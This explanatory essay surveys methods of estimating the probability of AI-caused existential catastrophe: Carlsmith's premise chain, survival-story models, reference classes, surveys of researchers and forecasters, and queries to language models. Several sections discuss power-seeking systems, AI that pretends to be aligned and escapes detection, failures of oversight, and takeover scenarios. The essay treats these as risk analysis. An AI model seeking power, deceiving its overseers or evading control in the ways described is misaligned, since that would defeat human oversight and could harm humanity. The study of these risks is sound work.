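One way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe is to break a credible route to it into steps, judge how likely each step is, and multiply the probabilities. Another is to find past events that resemble the arrival of advanced AI and count how often they ended in disaster. Neither method requires a poll of experts, but both depend heavily on judgement, so people who agree about nearly every fact can reach estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand.

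### Six premises and a product of 5%

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimates the chance that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. His argument concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from power over people. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

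| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
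| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith doubts the third and fifth premises most. He expects that building a system that would never seek power under any circumstances will be very hard. But developers only need a system that behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets, under the supervision they give it, and he is much less sure how hard that will be. The fifth premise is that the harm would grow from a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, to the loss of nearly all human power. He thinks it more likely than not that people would stop the process before it got that far.

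He would add a percentage point or two for AI takeovers that do not fit all six premises, and he asks readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood. When he used low and then high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%, but did not say there which premises had changed. Faster progress in AI could explain only part of the increase. Even if the first two premises were certain, his original probabilities for the other four would multiply to 9.9%, so he had probably also become more worried about a later step. A reader who now takes it as settled that people can and will build such systems would get about 10% from his original numbers.

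### What would bring 5% down to 1%

The product has to fall by a factor of about five. Lowering the third premise alone from 40% to 8% would bring the total to 1.0%, and lowering all six by about a quarter would have roughly the same effect. A reader who is slightly more optimistic than Carlsmith about every premise therefore ends up as far from his estimate as one who thinks the alignment problem will probably be easy.

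The third premise is that safe systems are much harder to build. By Bayes' rule, lowering its probability to 8% takes evidence nearly eight times as likely if the premise is false as if it is true. One reason Carlsmith doubts the premise is that he thinks developers might get a long way by training hard against any power-seeking they can observe. An experiment would support this if it showed that such training also removes power-seeking when the system has every reason to think nobody is watching.

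He also regards pretending to be aligned as a fairly specific behaviour, because the system has to care about what happens after its release, stand to gain enough from being released, and escape detection. If some researchers deliberately trained models to deceive, and others caught every one without being told which they were, the last condition would be much harder to meet.

Neither result would lower the premise's probability much if safe systems still cost far more to build than risky ones, because the premise is about how the two compare.

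Lowering the probability of one premise can change the others, though. Suppose better tests justified the cut to 8%. The remaining cases would be ones where good tests missed the problem, so serious harm after release would be more likely. If that raised the fourth premise from 65% to 90%, the total would be 1.4% instead of 1.0%.

The fourth and fifth premises depend heavily on how people respond to early failures. A record of quick and effective responses could lower the probability of both. Halving each would bring the total to 1.3%, even without progress on alignment.

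### Four ways to survive

Carlsmith's premises describe what would have to go wrong. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways in which humanity could come through:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity.
- **Cultural plateau:** people ban the research that would make it that powerful.
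- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals prevent it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of doing so.

Catastrophe happens only if all four fail. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to a series of biased coins. If the first lands heads, humanity survives. If it lands tails, humanity tosses the next one, and four tails in a row mean destruction. The bias of each coin is therefore the chance that a route works once the earlier ones have failed. They work through several sets of numbers:

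| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Hopes mainly for alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Hopes mainly for a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's numbers because every route faces a serious obstacle. Talent and money are pouring into AI research. A lasting ban would need the whole world to agree, although each country would gain by breaking it. Powerful systems might compete with people for resources and resist human attempts to control them. The more powerful the systems become, the more reliable oversight has to be. They conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". For instance,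 someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must still be more than 75% confident in alignment or oversight to keep the risk below 5%.

By the same arithmetic, the risk drops below 1% once each route has less than about a 32% chance of failing. Someone who gives every route a 70% chance of succeeding gets 0.8%, so optimists can reach an estimate below 1% without 90% confidence in any route.

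These figures also cover a few thousand years. Scientific obstacles are much more likely to hold for one century than for thirty, so limiting the estimate to this century raises the probability of the technical plateau and lowers the total risk. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They exclude a future in which AI holds political power but leaves people free in their private lives, although many people would call that disempowerment. The moderate optimist's 6% is therefore not directly comparable to Carlsmith's 5%, even though the numbers are close.

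### Routes that fail together

Judging each route in the table on its own and then multiplying is an easy mistake that can understate the chance that all four fail. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy to manage, in which case each route fails 20% of the time, or hard to manage, in which case each fails 80% of the time. Each route then has a 50% chance of failing overall, and multiplying the four gives the moderate optimist's 6.25%. But the chance that all four fail is the average of 0.2⁴ and 0.8⁴, or 20.6%. Once three routes have failed, AI is almost certainly hard to manage, so the fourth has a 79% chance of failing.

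The routes could easily fail for the same reason. Fierce competition between companies or states would make a ban harder to agree on, leave less time for alignment research and tempt developers to skimp on oversight. Evidence that competition had eased would therefore lower the estimated risk, because all three routes would be more likely to succeed.

The success of one route can also make another less likely to succeed. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, so the city survives and nobody feels the need to restrict AI. By 2040 developers have built a system that gets past the technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, people might have banned further development in time. Cappelen and colleagues do not recommend causing accidents, but they want people to be ready to use one to secure a ban.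 So when a safety measure works without causing alarm, the risk estimate should fall by less than the measure's success alone would justify.

### Which outcome needs more to go right?

Both methods multiply numbers below one, so a longer list of premises lowers the estimated risk even when nothing about the world has changed. Someone who gives each premise a probability of at most 90% will get at most 53% from six premises and at most 28% from twelve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this kind of error the "Multiple Stage Fallacy".

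Carlsmith takes the worry seriously and adds two others. People may set the later probabilities too low because they find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of his premises were false, so his product is a lower bound. As a check, he restated the argument with three premises (65%, 35% and 20%) and again in terms of survival, and got about 5% each time. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because he chose the numbers to be consistent.

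But splitting a question into steps only reveals uncertainty that was already there. If a catastrophe requires six separate things to happen, someone who estimates the overall probability directly may overlook most of them.

The philosopher Leonard Dung made the opposite objection, that the list of survival stories may leave out ways to survive, such as a world with many superhuman AI systems in which the aligned ones restrain the rest. If so, the resulting estimate is an upper bound. A fifth route that had a 50% chance of working would cut the moderate optimist's estimate from 6.25% to 3.1%.

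Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that the omissions matter much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The friend might have some other reason, but probably won't. This comparison makes the method seem more reliable than it should, because we know from experience why people miss parties but have no experience of a species surviving the arrival of superhuman AI.

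We could conclude that the true risk lies between Carlsmith's lower bound and the upper bound from the survival stories only if both used the same definition and period and the individual probabilities were right. Even a complete list gives a bad estimate if its probabilities are wrong.

The different calculations reflect a disagreement about how a catastrophe could happen. People who think it unlikely tend to picture one long series of events that could be stopped at any step, while people who think it likely tend to picture the same danger arising repeatedly and having to be controlled every time. If twenty projects each build a dangerous system and each has an independent 97% chance of keeping it under control, the chance that all twenty succeed is only 54%.

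A single line in either list can hide this kind of repetition. If oversight has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year, the chance that it fails at least once is about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years.

These repeated chances matter most if a single failure is enough to cause catastrophe. If people and other AI systems can contain a system that has escaped control, a few failures among twenty projects would cause trouble but not catastrophe. If they cannot, the 46% is close to the chance of catastrophe. Real incidents in which people contained a capable system that was trying to evade them would therefore be better evidence for a low estimate than a longer list of premises.

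### An estimate that rose mostly because its author changed the formula

Two step-based estimates by the blogger Liam Robins show how much the result depends on how the steps are structured. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) began with eleven claims, collected by the podcaster Liron Shapira, that people give as reasons not to expect disaster. These include claims that advanced AI isn't coming soon, that intelligence brings moral goodness, and that alignment is solvable. Combining his probabilities for the eleven claims gave a 30.63% chance that AI would doom humanity by 2040.

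He then multiplied this by three factors. The first was 0.75, because so many past predictions of doom had failed. The second was 0.2, because superforecasters, generalists with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, thought the risk was tiny. The third was 0.6, because AI developers and senior officials did not seem worried. The result was 2.76%.

A reader commented that the three factors had largely determined the answer. Their product is 0.09, so the result could never exceed 9%, even for someone certain that all eleven claims were false. This limit arose because Robins called the factors Bayes factors but multiplied a probability by them, while Bayes' rule multiplies odds. Applying them correctly reduces his 30.63% to 3.8%.

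A bigger problem is that the factors overlap. Superforecasters presumably know that earlier predictions of doom were wrong and that AI companies are pressing ahead. An estimate that counts the superforecasters' opinion as well as those two facts may count the same evidence twice.

A year later he put the risk at 17.42%. By then he gave his 2025 figures as 37.5% before the adjustments and 3.38% after them. The new figure before adjustment was 42.22%, so the year's events had raised it by less than five percentage points. AI systems had caused several alarming but survivable incidents, and because people had paid attention, he thought they were more likely to notice a rogue system in time.

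Most of the increase came from the adjustments. He dropped the factors for failed predictions and for unworried insiders. He also replaced the factor of 0.2 for the superforecasters with a weighted average, giving 60% weight to their figure of 0.88% and 40% to his own.

| | Starting figure of 37.5% | Starting figure of 42.22% |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 method | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| 2026 method | 15.5% | 17.4% |

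The new starting figure changes the estimate by less than two points with either method (reading across the table), while the new method changes it by at least twelve (reading down). Part of the change in method reflected events, since company leaders and officials had begun to speak much more openly about the danger. But removing only the factor for insiders from the 2025 method would have given 6.3%.

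He acknowledges that the 60% weight is largely arbitrary, and a weight of 80% would have given 9.1%. Someone who saw only the headline figures, 2.76% and 17.42%, might think that AI had become six times as dangerous in a year. When a published estimate changes, it helps to check what the old formula would give with the new facts.

### Reference classes

Even a careful step-by-step argument may describe a future that never happens. Carlsmith's own argument struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions are usually wrong. Psychologists who study forecasting therefore recommend starting from the base rate in a reference class, a set of comparable past cases, and then adjusting for what is special about the case at hand.

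Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes for the risk that superhuman AI causes human extinction. For each class he gathered several measurements and took a weighted average. These are his figures for a fifty-year period:

| What he compares superhuman AI to | Lowest and highest measurement | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Other proposed causes of human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |
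| AI systems to date | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Consumer products with serious defects | near 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| More capable species, judged by the share of other species they wiped out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |

The highest average is more than 1,200 times the lowest. To reach 10%, someone who starts from 0.005%, or about one in a million a year, needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2,000, while someone who starts from 6.7% needs a ratio of only about 1.5. The choice of reference class therefore largely determines their estimates before either considers any facts about AI.

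The lowest figure, 0.005%, comes from threats such as asteroids, exploding stars and biological attacks, for which researchers have some data. Freitas-Groff gives two reasons to include AI among them. For now, AI is another danger that people argue could end humanity, and any cause of extinction has to kill almost everyone at about the same time, which is hard. He still thinks the figure is probably too low for AI, because an AI system with a reason to kill people might, unlike an asteroid, look for survivors.

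The class of inventions has a different weakness. No invention has caused extinction, so Freitas-Groff needs a starting assumption to get an estimate above zero. His assumption gives an estimate of 0.5/(n + 1) after n threatening inventions and no extinctions, which is 4.5% for ten inventions and 0.6% for eighty. Another common assumption gives 1/(n + 2), or 8.3% for ten inventions. The estimate therefore depends mainly on how many inventions one counts as threatening and which starting assumption one chooses.

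The estimate also depends on the method of averaging. For species, the ordinary average is 6.7%, but an average that multiplies the odds instead of adding the probabilities gives 0.5% from the same measurements. The ordinary average is higher because a few very high values dominate it. It makes sense to use the ordinary average if one of the comparisons is right and nobody knows which. Multiplying the odds makes more sense if all the comparisons are rough measurements of the same quantity.

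Freitas-Groff combines the classes in different ways and gets chances of extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He also estimates the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control, using comparisons such as the share that governments and companies hold today, and gets averages of 16% to 26%. He expects the existential risk, which includes permanent disempowerment, to lie between the two sets of figures. That is plausible, but a share of resources is not a probability, and companies already control a great deal without having permanently disempowered anyone.

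### Failed prophecies and displaced species

People who think the risk is negligible often cite the long record of failed predictions of doom. The essay *On AI Doom* reviews the modern cases. Scientists on the Manhattan Project feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, calculated that it would not, and mostly stopped worrying. Biologists paused work on recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed it under safety rules the next year, and few of them had feared extinction. The millennium bug caused little trouble after companies and governments spent an estimated $300–600 billion on repairs. Physicists never took seriously the public fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Climate scientists do not expect warming to cause human extinction.

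That leaves nuclear war as the only earlier danger that experts feared for decades as a threat to human survival. According to the essay, the world avoided it partly through an enormous diplomatic effort and came close to it more than once.

Narrowing the class like this makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves fewer past cases, so the record can lower an estimate less. Thousands of prophecies have failed, most of them religious, and judged against all of them the next one looks almost certain to fail. If the class has only one case, the formula for inventions gives 0.5/2, or 25%, which mostly reflects the starting assumption.

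The record is also biased, because nobody would survive to write down a prediction of extinction that came true. This is a good reason to give little weight to humanity's survival alone. The bias is much weaker for smaller disasters, since a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity today would leave billions of witnesses. If new technologies rarely cause disasters even on that scale, that is evidence that they seldom come close to causing extinction.

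People who think the risk is high prefer to compare humans with the animals that humans displaced. About half of large animal species died out soon after people reached their part of the world. But Freitas-Groff points out that humans are the only intelligent species he knows of that has caused extinctions on this scale. The figure falls from 50% to about 6% when averaged over all eight species of great ape, and to about 0.1% when averaged over all 450 or so species of primate. All three figures use the same evidence about extinctions and differ only in which species they include.

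Carlsmith has a similar doubt, since chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. He also notes that people can shape the AI systems they build, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved. How much this helps depends on how well people can shape those systems, which is the issue in his third premise.

Critics call this kind of exchange "reference-class tennis", because each side keeps responding with the comparison it prefers. Freitas-Groff still finds the exercise useful because it shows which comparison a person has to rely on to get a high or a low number. Future evidence could also favour one comparison over another. If increasingly capable AI systems keep failing as cars and medicines do, by breaking down or having side effects, the records of products and inventions will become the better guide. If the systems start competing with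 people for money, computers or influence, the comparison with species will become stronger.

Even without the comparison with species, the risk would not be negligible, because the average for inventions is still 3.9%. To justify a figure near 0.005%, someone would have to show that advanced AI is no more likely than an asteroid to work against the people trying to survive it.

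## What experts, forecasters and language models estimate

Lists of premises and historical comparisons leave readers to supply the probabilities, so another approach is to ask many informed people for an overall estimate. Well-known individuals disagree enormously, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* shows. Roman Yampolskiy, who researches AI safety, puts the chance of doom at 99.99%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said 10–25%. The AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. These people do not all mean the same thing by doom. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure is 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

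Journalists also tend to quote people with striking views. A survey can reduce that problem by putting one question to a large, defined group.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the third survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in autumn 2023. Some were asked how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no end date. The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Other respondents answered the same question limited to the next 100 years, giving a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%.

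AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median answer to the general question had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. When AI Impacts pooled all versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. A quarter gave 1% or less, as the commentator Richard Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*.

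The doubling of the median exaggerates the change. People tend to answer in round numbers like 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when only a few people change their minds. In the pooled 2024 answers, if two in every hundred respondents had said 5% instead of 10%, the median would have dropped below 10%. The mean rose by only about two percentage points between the surveys.

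The 2024 answers were also more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them, so they don't reflect researchers' reactions to anything that happened in 2025 or 2026.

### How one survey can produce several headlines

According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, journalists summarized the 2023 result by saying researchers thought there was "a 5 percent chance" that AI could wipe out humanity. That wording leaves out disempowerment and makes the figure sound like a consensus, although the middle 90% of answers to the general question ranged from 0% to 70%.

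The median and the mean can be so far apart because a few high answers raise the mean but not the median. If ten researchers answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%, their median would be 5% and their mean 16.3%, close to the real figures. If the two highest answers were both 100% instead, the mean would rise to 24.3% and the median would stay at 5%.

The median describes a typical respondent and is not affected by how extreme the other answers are. The mean makes more sense for someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right, because the few who expect disaster might be the ones who understand the problem. But a few careless answers can change the mean a lot.

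Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors report in the journal version of the 2023 survey that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the version of the question. The median was 10% for the version about catastrophe caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, twice the median for the general question. Losing control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophe of that kind cannot be more likely than an AI catastrophe of any kind. Naming a cause probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

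Questions about timing show a much larger effect. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. The two events are nearly the same, but the dates are 56 years apart, and AI Impacts could not fully explain why. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, puts the difference in the 2023 survey at more than 69 years.

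The definition of a catastrophe can matter even more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks a better than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if developers and governments carried on as usual. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost. This definition helps explain why the results sound far more alarming than those of the researcher surveys.

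### Who answers

For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, compared with about 15% for the 2023 survey. It analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

A reader who commented on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI were less likely to open the survey. If the 10% who replied in 2024 gave an average of 18.3%, and the other 90% would have given an average of 2%, the average for everyone invited would be 3.6%. Nobody knows whether the two groups differ by that much. The reader acknowledged that the organisers had tried to reduce the bias. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues that people underrate their method because they misunderstand it.

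The sample could also be biased in the other direction. People who go into AI research may be unusually hopeful about it. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme example of how much the sample can affect estimates. The audience at a Harvard University event on AI risk answered a slightly altered version of the general question beforehand. Their mean was 50.5%, about three times that of the researchers in 2023. People who attend such an event are likely to be worried about AI risk already, although the altered wording and the two years of AI progress between the surveys may also have raised the figure.

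Researchers can also think a catastrophe is fairly likely without it being their main concern. Portfolio cites another study in which only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern. In the 2024 survey, 83% thought AI-generated misinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 46% thought the same of a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals.

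The estimates also do not translate directly into a policy. When AI Impacts asked researchers what pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 34% chose slower and 29% chose the current pace. Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) that more than half of respondents to a different survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

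### Forecasters in a tournament

Their record in forecasting tournaments might make superforecasters better judges of the risk than AI researchers. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought superforecasters and specialists together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. For months, they exchanged arguments and tried to change one another's minds. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*:

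| Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The AI experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters'. It is lower than the researchers' 5% in 2023, but the tournament question had an end date and did not cover disempowerment, which would both tend to lower the answer. The gap may therefore overstate how much the AI experts and the researchers disagree.

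The arguments changed few minds, even though the organisers paid people for persuading others. A 2023 follow-up study traced much of the disagreement to differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

The Institute now runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and successful forecasters. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues report that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies predict. About half of the variation in the forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The Institute asked for the chance that by 2040 AI will solve or help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts gave 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

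The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answers new questions every month. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, which covered the speed of AI progress and its effects on American life. In late spring, the Institute also asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed at least 10% of the world's population, according to a Bloomberg article summarised by the Greek site Insider.gr. Bloomberg's writers called the polling the best attempt they knew of to forecast such things. They concluded that AI will probably not kill everyone, but that the odds that it will are worryingly high.

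An answer to the 10% question sets an upper limit on the chance that AI causes a sudden extinction, since extinction would also meet the 10% threshold. But a catastrophe that only just met the threshold would leave more than seven billion people alive, so the chance of extinction could be much lower. The question does not cover disempowerment.

### Have the forecasters earned trust?

In 2025, the Institute checked some of the tournament's short-term forecasts and reported that both superforecasters and AI experts had underestimated AI progress.

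AI researchers have a similar record. In AI Impacts' surveys, the year by which they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reports that researchers also moved their forecasts earlier for 21 of 32 shorter-term milestones between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. If their forecasts had made full use of what they knew, later surveys should have been about as likely to move the dates later as earlier. The date for outperforming humans at every task moved earlier three times, once by twelve years, which suggests that researchers underestimated how fast AI would progress.

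This is a reason to distrust their dates, but it has less bearing on their estimates of extinction. Like Ord's 10%, such an estimate combines a judgement about whether advanced AI will arrive with one about what happens if it does. Success at forecasting benchmark scores is evidence of skill only at the first. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by giving advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2100. Learning that it was certain to arrive would double the estimate, but only to 0.76%. To get near 10%, the forecaster would also have to decide that advanced AI was much more likely to cause extinction once it arrived.

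The mistakes may still matter for that second judgement, because someone who underestimated AI because they always expect the world to change slowly may be making the same mistake about catastrophe. But a person can expect faster progress without expecting disaster, just as an engineer who correctly predicted the spread of cars may not have been good at predicting road deaths.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out a mathematical reason why forecasts of rare events are hard to check. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability, while the other never reports less than 1%, so a one-in-a-million event gets a forecast 10,000 times too high. The first forecaster is clearly better, but it would take an enormous number of events to tell this from their scores.

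One common method, the logarithmic score, rewards forecasters according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. Another, the Brier score, penalises the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the second forecaster's minimum is ε, the number of forecasts needed to tell the two apart is roughly

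1/ε⁴ with the logarithmic score, and 1/ε⁶ with the Brier score.

With a minimum of 1%, this means about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score. The numbers are this large because few events have probabilities below 1%, and overestimating those few barely worsens the forecaster's score. Larger errors require fewer forecasts. With a minimum of 10%, the same formula gives about ten thousand with the logarithmic score, which is still far more than anyone has made about comparable events.

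Forecasters are more easily penalized for underestimating a risk than for overestimating it. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero chance to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor think this encourages people who are unsure whether a risk is 0.01% or 1% to give the higher figure. They also suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting, which would make forecasters' estimates too high overall.

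A good record shows that a forecaster can weigh evidence sensibly, but it can't show whether 0.38% is more accurate than 0.01% or 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they had to rely on one group's figures, they would choose the superforecasters', because past research found that trained forecasters do better than specialists. That argument is weaker here because superforecasters did not foresee AI's progress either, as their answers to the tournament's short-term AI questions showed.

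### What 241 language models say

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' general question, word for word. He asked each model for a probability, a 90% confidence range, the most likely cause of a catastrophe and a short explanation. On 6 November 2026, he queried each model five times at every available reasoning setting, from none to maximum, without web access.

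The models' median estimate was 10.0%, with 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' answers in 2023 varied five times as much. Loss of control over AI was listed as the most likely cause in 88% of the models' answers.

More reasoning barely changed the estimates, although it raised the upper end of the range by a few points. Newer models' estimates were closer together than those of older models, but no higher. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. In Kauk's statistical model, a typical language model costing $0.03 per million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) gives an estimate of 7.0%, and one costing $16 gives 13.2%.

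This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent sources would be, because developers train language models on overlapping collections of human writing, including published surveys on this question and Ord's estimate of 10%. In 18% of their explanations, the models mentioned experts, researchers, surveys or similar sources. Developers also train their models in similar ways to answer sensitive questions cautiously. Kauk concludes that the answers are probably an average of what people have written, shaped by this later training.

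Statistics gives a rough measure of how much information is left. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, then n models are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the 241 models are worth about ten. With 0.5, they are worth two. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but the close agreement between models suggests that it could be high.

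The models may also share errors with the people whose writing they were trained on. Someone who has already taken the surveys into account would count much of the same evidence twice by adding the models' 10%. The models would probably have produced about the same figure whether the true risk was 1% or 50%, so it should hardly change an estimate.

An average of human opinion does not obviously explain the higher figures from more expensive models. Kauk raises the possibility that capable models are beginning to draw on some knowledge of their own abilities, but says his results don't show this. More capable models might just be better at reproducing the views of the people who write most about the subject. He suggests training models without the published estimates and checking whether they still give similar answers. If they did, they would at least not be simply repeating the surveys.

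### Should such numbers guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on such estimates, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that for AI there are no sufficiently similar past events to count and no reliable theory to calculate from. By contrast, insurers can calculate the risk of a car accident from millions of past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids with physics and a record of small impacts. Averaging many guesses about AI doesn't help if everyone shares the same biases.

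Narayanan and Kapoor also make a political argument. They argue that restricting AI would burden some people and companies, and that a democratic government owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, which a forecaster's hunch does not provide. People also interpret the same number differently. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that this was about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic.

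The usual reply is that a government cannot avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. Suppose a safety measure would sacrifice 1% of everything an existential catastrophe would destroy, and would halve the risk. The measure is worth adopting if the risk is above 2%. Officials who accept those figures and still reject the measure are acting as if the risk were below 2%, even if they never state a number. A doctoral researcher commenting on the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter suggests working out such thresholds first, because people only need to know the probability well enough to make a particular decision. With a 2% threshold, for example, the measure is worth adopting whether the risk is 10% or 30%.

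Numbers also make disagreements easier to see. Two officials can agree that a risk is "low" and discover only later that one meant 5% and the other meant one in a million.

Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer governments to choose policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates, including a negligible one. That is sensible where such policies exist, but it doesn't settle what to do about expensive measures that are worthwhile only if the risk is high. For those, they place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. They deliberately leave aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because nobody is using low estimates to justify limits on freedom. This may be a fair rule for deciding who has to justify a law, but estimating the risk requires considering errors in both directions. One reader argued that if forecasts in this area are so unreliable, their claim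 that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk needs justifying too.

Their criticism should make people less confident in every survey figure, but uncertainty doesn't justify a low estimate here, just as it didn't in Cowen's argument.

### What a stated 25% leaves out

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks part of the trouble is that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), he asks readers to imagine a six-sided die of which they have seen only three faces. One has a star on it and two are blank. He then asks three questions about the next roll:

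- How strong is the evidence that a star will come up? Only one face certainly has a star, so the answer is 1/6. Lohn calls this Belief.
- How far does the evidence leave room for a star? Two faces are certainly blank, so a star is possible on the other four, and the answer is 4/6. This is Plausibility.
- How probable is a star? One of the three visible faces has one, so a reasonable estimate is 1/3.

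Belief and Plausibility differ because three faces are unseen. Once someone has looked at every face, all three answers are the same, even though the roll is still random.

Lohn applies this to AI by dividing an expert's view into three numbers that add up to one: certainty that there will be a catastrophe (C), certainty that there will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and he calculates the probability as C/(C + N). Two experts can then give the same probability for very different reasons:

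| | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 |
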